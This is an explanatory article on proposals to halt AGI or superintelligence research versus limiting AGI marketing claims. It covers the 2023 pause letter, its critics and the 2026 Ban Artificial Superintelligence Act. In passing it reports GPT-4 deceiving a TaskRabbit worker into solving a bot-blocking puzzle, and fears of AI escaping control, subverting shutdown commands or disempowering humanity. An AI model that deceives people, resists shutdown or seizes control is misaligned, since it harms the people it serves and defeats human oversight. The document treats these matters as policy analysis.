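# Halting AGI research and opposing AGI marketing: what critics ask for and the harms they cite

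## What AGI means, and the difference between stopping research and stopping a claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that companies together worth more than a trillion dollars say they are racing towards AGI. Yet researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI, and they have no generally accepted test for it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

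The race to build AGI has drawn two kinds of opposition. Some critics want companies to stop trying to build it, either temporarily or permanently. Some object to the marketing, because they think companies use the term "AGI" to sell products, raise money and influence governments with a promise that nobody can check. The same people often make both complaints, so the two are easy to confuse, but a government could fully address one without addressing the other.

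### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, and he already defined it by usefulness. In a passage quoted on AI Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, he describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

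The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term, heard of Gubrud's article only years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a less provocative title than "Real AI", their working title. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the people who had built good chess computers, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the idea that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also had doubts about the new name, since no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

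In those days only a small group used the term. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked of building thinking machines during the lean 1990s. Then companies took up the term. Legg co-founded the laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, who hesitated before saying "AGI" aloud on a stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, according to a profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. OpenAI brought the term to a much bigger audience. It wrote AGI into its charter in April 2018, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). A year later the company set up a new legal structure, which Brockman and Sutskever said in *The OpenAI Mission* was meant to pursue the mission and "in particular to raise more capital". The AI Now Institute, a policy research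 group critical of the industry, believes the term changed over these years from shorthand for a scientific ambition to a centrepiece of marketing.

### Three definitions, and one system that passes and fails

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is "highly autonomous" and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The academic paper *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to be at least as versatile and as proficient in its thinking as a "well-educated adult".

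Only the third definition comes with a score. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning and keep what one has learned.

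A system with full marks in nine domains and the same zero in the tenth would score 90%, so by this measure it would not be AGI. It would still satisfy the charter if it outperformed people at most paid work, even if it forgot everything overnight and somebody had to give it the files again each morning. Conversely, a system could equal a well-educated adult in all ten domains and score 100%, yet do worse than a surgeon, a tax lawyer or an electrician at their own jobs, just as a well-educated adult would. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set out to measure human-level AI and leave "economy-level" AI to others. They also leave out motor skills, which much paid work requires.

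The two measures also differ for a more general reason. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a firm may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap and easy to copy, so the replacement is weak evidence that the machine thinks as well as the worker did. There is also no labour market for some kinds of thinking.

The phrase "generally smarter than humans" is unclear in a different way. When Information Age put it to Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, she asked which humans it meant, smarter at what, and with what tools. The word "generally" is also ambiguous, because Musser explains that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas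 of Google counts those early models as AGI because they were general. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean superhuman ability across the board would not.

Aguilera Briones made the comparison more formally, starting from a claim common between 2023 and 2025 that existing systems were already AGI because they beat an educated adult at many individual tasks. The systems could qualify under definitions based on task performance, given a favourable choice of tasks, but not under definitions based on a full cognitive profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that the systems were broadly replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details are open to argument. The systems are now old, but the definitions still conflict.

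Test results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can be quoted accurately both for and against a claim of AGI. The nonprofit ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it tests for part of this with unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 99.9% when it could carry its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

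Whoever defines AGI also decides when it has arrived. Aguilera Briones observes that the timing can move share prices and trigger or postpone regulation. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once had a contract that tied AGI's arrival to $100 billion in profits.

### Stopping the work and stopping the talk

A research restriction is a rule or request that stops or limits the building of certain AI systems, whatever those systems are called. It may be a permanent ban or a pause, which temporarily stops work above some stated level. Such proposals also come from within the industry. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models, though it also said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable.

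A claim restriction limits what people may say about an AI system but does not restrict its development. Consumer law has long limited advertising in this way, requiring advertisers to have evidence (substantiation) for objective claims but not for vague praise (puffery).

The two are independent. Suppose, for example, that a country adopts one rule of each kind. The first forbids training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The second forbids telling customers or investors, without good evidence, that a system is AGI or soon will be. Four imaginary laboratories, none of which has such evidence, respond as follows.

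| Laboratory | What it does | Limit on training | Limit on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Trains ever larger models and says they are nearly AGI | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Birch | Trains the same models and drops the word and the promise | Breaks it | Obeys it |
| Cedar | Stops training and goes on advertising its old chatbot as AGI | Obeys it | Breaks it |
| Dogwood | Stops training and makes no such claim | Obeys it | Obeys it |

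All four are possible, so we can't tell from a laboratory's compliance with one rule whether it obeys the other. Which laboratory should worry us depends on the harm we have in mind. Birch is as dangerous as Alder if the fear is that a powerful system will escape human control, because their models are the same and only their marketing differs. If we are worried that savers will invest their pensions in a company because of false claims about AGI, the danger comes from Cedar, and Birch is harmless. Cedar is more realistic than it may look, since a firm that trains nothing and resells another company's model as "AGI" is in the same position.

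OpenAI partly resembles Birch. In April 2026 it published a new statement of principles, which Euronews (2026) read as a sign that the company cared less about AGI than it had in 2018. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the term AGI only twice. It also defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which does not fit a firm that is winding down. The resemblance is imperfect because one of the two uses of AGI is in the mission itself, and because the company has taken up other grand terms. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said people at the company now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". A restriction on claims would therefore have to cover the substance of the promise, since a ban on the term AGI alone would miss this language.

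Stopping AGI research and stopping claims about AGI are logically independent, but each could still affect the other. If the promise of AGI attracts the money that pays for training, limiting that promise may slow training. A laboratory barred from training would also have less to promise. The size of either effect is an empirical question.

Drafting can also confuse the two. If the first rule had said "stop before you reach AGI", Alder could have kept training and replied, with some justification, that it had not yet reached AGI by its preferred definition. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can apply a legal trigger until someone has defined the category it names. Researchers can study how systems behave and what risks they pose without using the label. A research restriction can also avoid the label if its limit is set in computing power or tested abilities, which leaves only the lesser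 problem of choosing a good measure.

### Demands of other kinds

Many critics challenge AGI as a research goal rather than asking for limits on what laboratories build or say. Some want researchers to pursue a different goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this request, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a replacement, arguing that human cognition is not general. A laboratory could adopt a new goal and still train models just as large as before. Others reject the goal outright. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, Bender and Hanna argue that the idea of measurable general intelligence has racist and ableist roots, an objection that more careful advertising would not address.

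Critics also target funding. Hanna and Bender (2025) complain in *The Myth of AGI* that the label helps executives collect billions in private capital and, more alarmingly, public funds. Someone who agrees might want a government to spend those public funds on schools or other branches of science, which would make large models harder to afford without making them illegal. They might also want to tax the biggest AI firms or break them up. Splitting Alder in two would change who owns each half and how much it can spend, but both could still train models and use the term "AGI".

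Two of the harms behind these demands are overclaiming and resource concentration. Overclaiming is saying more about what a system can do, or soon will do, than the evidence supports. People can overclaim sincerely, and doing so is one cause of AI hype, which is exaggerated public expectation from any source. Resource concentration is the gathering of money, computing power, data, energy and talent in a few firms or in one line of research. Concentration in a few firms is a separate complaint from concentration in one line of research, because a field with a hundred small companies could still leave every approach to AI but one short of resources.

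Critics make many kinds of demands, so it helps to ask the same six questions about each letter, bill or research paper: who is making the demand, who it is addressed to, what would have to stop, what could continue, which harm the critics cite, and who would enforce it.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Work on AGI could therefore continue, with OpenAI's help. The promise is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and gives no outside body the power to decide when the promise takes effect.

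## The 2023 letter asking for a pause, and the reply from critics of AI hype

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, whereas the promise in OpenAI's charter lets OpenAI judge for itself when to stop competing. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023).

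Within days, four researchers whose work the institute had cited to support its letter published a reply. They accused the institute of spreading hype and asked for quite different rules.

### The terms of the pause

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, though it named no government, law or penalty. It also quoted OpenAI's suggestion of limiting the growth of computing power "at some point" and said that point was "now".

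During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that this work would take longer than six months and presents the pause as a way to gather political will. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed which ones to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. The AI laboratories had a stronger commercial motive to continue than the biologists had, but the institute suspected that they would privately welcome a pause and kept training because their competitors did.

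The institute said that the pause would not affect AI development in general or products already on sale, and that very few companies could train at the level in question. It wanted researchers to work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. It did not ask for any limit on what companies said about those systems, so Cedar, the imaginary laboratory that stops training but keeps advertising its old chatbot as AGI, would have complied in full.

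The weakest part of the letter's drafting was its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face and one of the four who replied, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what met it. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers treat the total computation used to train a model as a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount, which it did not specify. To comply, a company would have needed to know how much computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and a company with a more efficient training method could have built a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

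The institute asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The systems of 2023 could already produce propaganda and do some paid work, and a limit on training bigger ones would not have stopped them. The pause makes more sense as a response to the fears about replacement and loss of control, which depend on systems that did not yet exist.

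The institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by a Microsoft team, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, to support its claim that existing systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Both companies had a financial interest in GPT-4, and Microsoft had announced two months earlier that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The institute's warning about the industry therefore relied partly on the industry's own account of its product. Bender and Hanna recount that *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* first took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. The team deleted the definition after the two critics told them what else the editorial contained.

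The institute now counts 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute blamed the fakes on a leak before publication and began verifying names.

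### The reply from the researchers it cited

The first work in the institute's list of supporting research was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. On 31 March 2023, the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to how the institute had used it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them.

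They listed the harms they thought the institute had ignored. Companies were exploiting workers and taking huge amounts of data to make products that enriched a handful of firms. Synthetic text and images were spreading, reproducing old forms of oppression and polluting the supply of information. The concentration of power in a few hands was worsening social inequality.

The letter addressed some of these harms, although Gebru and colleagues wrote that it addressed none. The institute asked about propaganda, called for liability when AI causes harm, and insisted that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions alone. It did not mention the people who label data or filter violent material for low pay, or the artists whose work was used in training sets.

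Gebru and colleagues accused the institute of hype because, they argued, language such as its "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text on the screen and trust the output more than they should. In their account, people also start to blame the machine when something goes wrong, which lets the company that built it escape responsibility. The effect is the same whether the speaker admires or fears the imagined mind, so they could accuse a critic of the industry of advertising on its behalf.

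The critics also questioned the motives of the institute behind the letter. They called it a longtermist organisation, meaning one that believes the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that suited the institute's supporters. According to PC Gamer, the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. The institute's outlook and funding are reasons to read its claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

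The critics wanted regulation that enforces transparency rather than a pause. They argued that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists, and immigrants subject to automated border surveillance. They did not trust academics to decide for everyone, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money.

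A company could have met all these demands while training a model ten times the size of GPT-4. The statement criticized the race towards larger models as a series of choices made for profit, but it asked for regulation of companies' conduct and did not ask for a halt to training.

### A system with no defined job

In 2024, Gebru, one of the four, went further in a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, arguing that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but not one whose purpose nobody has defined.

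A program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, for example, has a specific job that determines how to test it. Engineers collect scans with known diagnoses, taken from the kinds of machines and patients the hospital will have. They decide in advance how many errors are too many, then count the tumours the program misses and the healthy patients it flags. A system that will supposedly do anything has no list of tasks from which to draw test cases and no agreed rate of failure. Hendrycks and colleagues' score would not help much, since even a perfect score would leave open whether a hospital, a bank or an army was going to use the system.

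The argument proves less than it may seem to, because testers can look for particular dangers in a general system without knowing everything people will do with it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute cited one finding, that the model could trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. But such tests can find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. People can always give a general system a task that nobody tested, and finding no faults on other tasks is poor evidence of how it will handle that one.

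The pause letter demanded that future systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the institute seems to have thought that experts could write adequate protocols for this. If Gebru and Torres are right that the goal of building a fully general system rules out such protocols, no such system could ever meet the letter's standard, and a six-month pause that ended only when someone met it would go on indefinitely.

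Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work instead on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible. Their request is a restriction on research, though it has no legal force. In some ways it is stricter than the letter, because it has no end date and no threshold in computing power. It could apply to a small project as well as a large one if the aim was a system that does everything.

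Most of the controversy over the paper has been about its account of where the pursuit of AGI came from. As Bender (2026) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence*, Gebru and Torres trace it to a family of ideologies they call "TESCREAL", which includes transhumanism and longtermism and which they say has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes these beliefs as only loosely connected and doubts that the label explains much. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. Neither objection undermines the argument that nobody can certify an all-purpose machine as safe, because that argument doesn't depend on where the ambition to build one came from.

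### The remedies in *The AI Con*

Bender later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They approve of some machine learning, including spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists, provided each tool has a clear scope, suitable training data and thorough tests.

Bender and Hanna cite a series of cases as evidence of harm. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in January 2020 because a facial recognition search had wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a theft. A court fined a lawyer who had filed a brief with precedents from ChatGPT, some of which did not exist. Meta promoted Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, as able to summarise research and solve mathematical problems, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because scientists kept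 finding fabrications. In each case, they write, someone oversold an automated system, people relied on it, and those people or others got hurt.

The cases show that overclaiming can do harm without any superintelligence, but they do not support every remedy that the critics of hype propose. Facial recognition is a narrow tool with a defined task, so neither Gebru and Torres's advice nor a ban on training AGI would have helped Williams. He needed a rule about what police may do with a match.

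The book does propose such rules. Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR*, lists its three principles for government: enforce existing laws without exempting AI, draw bright lines around unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. Bender and Hanna also suggest that readers themselves resist by asking who benefits from a system and how its makers evaluated it, refusing to use it if the answers are unavailable, and mocking friends who post AI-generated art. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Hanna pointed to the Writers Guild of America, whose members struck for 148 days in 2023, as the best-known example of a union bargaining over generative AI, and Bender called laws that protect the right to organise an important kind of AI regulation.

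None of these proposals restricts research as it stands. A ban on certain uses would still allow research, as would enforcing consumer law, which partly restricts what companies can claim. The burden of proof is less clear-cut. A company could still train any model it liked, but it could not sell the model until it had shown that it was harmless. That is easy for a spell-checker but might be impossible for a general chatbot, for the reason Gebru and Torres give, and few investors would pay to train a model that nobody may sell. Bender might not object, since she told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that she sees no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT.

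| Who asks | Of whom | What would stop | Research restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Laboratories, or failing that governments | Training above the level of GPT-4 | Yes, for six months or more |
| Gebru and colleagues | Regulators | Secrecy about training data and model design, and unlabelled synthetic media | No |
| Gebru and Torres | Researchers | Attempts to build AGI | Yes, voluntary and without an end date |
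| Bender and Hanna | Governments, workers and consumers | Forbidden uses, and sales of products not shown to be harmless | Not directly |

### Whether a warning is an advertisement

Bender argued on KQED that people who warn that a system is so powerful it will kill us all are still saying that it is very powerful. "Doomers" expect AI to destroy humanity and "boosters" expect it to solve every problem, but both believe that it is real, imminent and inevitable. In their book, she and Hanna call talk of "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe) a "ruse" that keeps the public too distracted to see daily harms. They say this talk suits AI's builders because it makes them look powerful.

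The description fits the pause letter badly in one respect, because someone who thinks AI is inevitable has no reason to ask for a halt. The institute also pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. Gebru and colleagues had a stronger case when they objected to the letter's phrase about giving society "a chance to adapt", which does suggest the technology is coming and everyone else must adjust.

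One way to judge the motive behind a warning is to ask what the person giving it stands to lose. The March letter's pause would have kept the leading laboratories from developing their next model, and Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment on the first day. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did sign a warning, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called for the world to make it a priority (Goudarzi, 2023). It did not call for a halt to any work, so the signatories could go on building the technology while telling the world how momentous it was. Bender's charge therefore has more force against this statement than against the letter. Musk's motive is harder to judge. He signed the letter and launched a rival laboratory, xAI, a few months later, so a pause for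 his competitors would have been convenient. But the institute had also consulted Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both academics, when it drafted the text.

Even a self-serving warning can be accurate. If a drug company advertises its painkiller as the strongest ever made, doctors should still worry about overdoses. Bender and Hanna support their case with investment figures, such as the $27.1 billion that venture capitalists put into AI in one quarter of 2024. These figures show that investors were putting a lot of money into AI, but not that talk of extinction attracted it.

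The Future of Life Institute had anticipated the complaint about hype. It replied that AI systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, that many leading scientists thought AGI achievable, and that no law of nature forbade it. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, but if not, the implications were profound. In 2023 the critics had good reason to object to calling GPT-4 "human-competitive", and it later did poorly on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But the institute was mainly worried about GPT-4's successors, and there it has the stronger case. GPT-5 scored about twice as high, and GPT-6 Astra has done better still on ARC Prize's puzzles, though test scores can't settle whether such a system is a "mind".

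The institute also denied that concern about future harms meant indifference to present ones. It said that discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage were "not mutually exclusive" with the dangers of stronger systems. It had already supported action against misleading AI claims by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so it agreed with the critics of hype at least about advertising. The institute is right that the two concerns are logically compatible, because a government can both require disclosure of training data and cap the size of training runs.

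The critics can reply that lawmakers have limited time. Bender and Hanna open their book with a meeting in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, began by asking the experts for their p(doom). They object that discussing that number takes time away from wrongful arrests. The worry is fair, but one meeting is not enough to show how large the effect is. Researchers have since run experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public.

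### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The institute still claimed some influence, saying that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states to adopt ethical principles for AI more quickly. Some of the letter's supporters moved into regulation. In October 2024, for example, the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

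In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The ban could last far longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it would apply to far fewer systems. The pause would have covered any model better than GPT-4, whereas the ban would allow companies to train much stronger models, as long as they were not superintelligent. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the institute's Anthony Aguirre, would allow work to continue on narrow tools, passive question-answering systems, and even general systems at a human but not superhuman level.

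The institute has also adopted some of its critics' language. In October 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter on AI licensing that was meant, according to its title, to address "both present harms and emerging threats". The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a concern close to the one Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring.

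The critics have since turned from the letter to the pursuit of AGI itself. Mitchell joined Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in asking researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding aim. Hanna and Bender believe that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Bender wants rigorous, even "severe", testing of any AI system before people use it, which would apply to chatbots already on sale as well as future systems.

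## The 2026 bill to ban artificial superintelligence

### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

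The sentence does not specify who should impose the prohibition or judge when to lift it. It also does not specify how to tell when enough scientists agree, or whether the public would consent through a poll, an election or a legislative vote. Since the prohibition stays until both conditions are met, any doubt about them favours keeping it.

Signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence describe it differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions are defensible, because someone who expects engineers to prove superintelligence safe within ten years can treat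 the proposal as a safety standard, while for someone who agrees with Gebru and Torres that nobody can certify an all-purpose machine, it is effectively a permanent ban.

More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. The list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but weaker evidence about the danger, since most military leaders and royals have no special knowledge of it.

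Some signatories also seem to have had other harms in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that what big technology companies meant by superintelligence was AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies" while earning a fortune from advertising. A ban on superintelligence would still allow companies to sell those products.

The institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults with the statement, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Most (73%) supported robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

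Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not support the status quo, some of whom may have been undecided or wanted fast development with some regulation. The 64% is the relevant figure, and it is still a large majority. But it is easy to agree that companies should prove a dangerous technology safe first, and the figure doesn't show how many people would still agree if that meant a slower search for cancer drugs or a Chinese lead in AI.

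### What the bill would do

By March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, had quoted the statement and the 2023 pause letter in a draft bill to halt the construction of data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They released its text on 23 September.

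The bill would ban any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, the ban would be permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to allow superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to reach that level. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system needs to meet only one definition, so a program that was bad at poetry and law might still count if it could seize control of power grids and weapons.

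Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that this means systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, that is, individual calculations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) times the number of word fragments it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion fragments would just cross the line:

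6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

A developer can calculate this total before training starts, which makes the threshold much clearer than the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". The right level is still a matter of judgement. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Both thresholds, like any limit on computation, would miss a developer who found a way to get more ability out of less training.

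The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The industry would therefore want the department staffed quickly, and a president friendly to the industry could appoint people who would write lenient rules. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This comes close to Bender and Hanna's principle that companies should have to prove their products harmless, but the bill would apply it only to the largest systems.

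The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which presumably means erasing every copy of the files that make up the trained model. That is feasible while the files are only on the developer's machines, but close to impossible once the developer has published them or a thief has copied them.

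A company that violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because the penalties also apply to the pause, an engineer could in principle go to prison for training a large model that turned out to be harmless.

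Abroad, the United States would seek to prevent superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

### Whether the ban would cover AGI

Many researchers use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so a ban on superintelligence as defined in the September summary would also have banned AGI. Sanders and Casar may not have intended this. On the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". The text that followed three weeks later seems to use this higher threshold. Stan describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reports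 that a system must exceed human cognitive ability.

The institute's definitions set an even higher threshold. One comes from the statement's preamble, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | AI significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
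| The institute's announcement of the statement | AI better than all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | AI at least equal to humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or easy to modify so that it is |
| The bill's text of 23 September 2026, as Stan reports it | AI better than humans in most domains or tasks |

Journalists added to the confusion when the 2025 statement came out. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the statement's target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", while SiliconANGLE reported that the signatories wanted to suspend AGI development.

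On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as AGI. If the definition in the bill's summary had already been law, Brockman's remark would have helped a prosecutor but would not have proved the case, because AGI in his sense might not meet the legal definition. The prosecutor could have cited Astra's results in very hard mathematics. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that Astra did not match human performance because it failed most of AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The outcome would have depended on how many kinds of task make "a broad range", which the summary does not specify.

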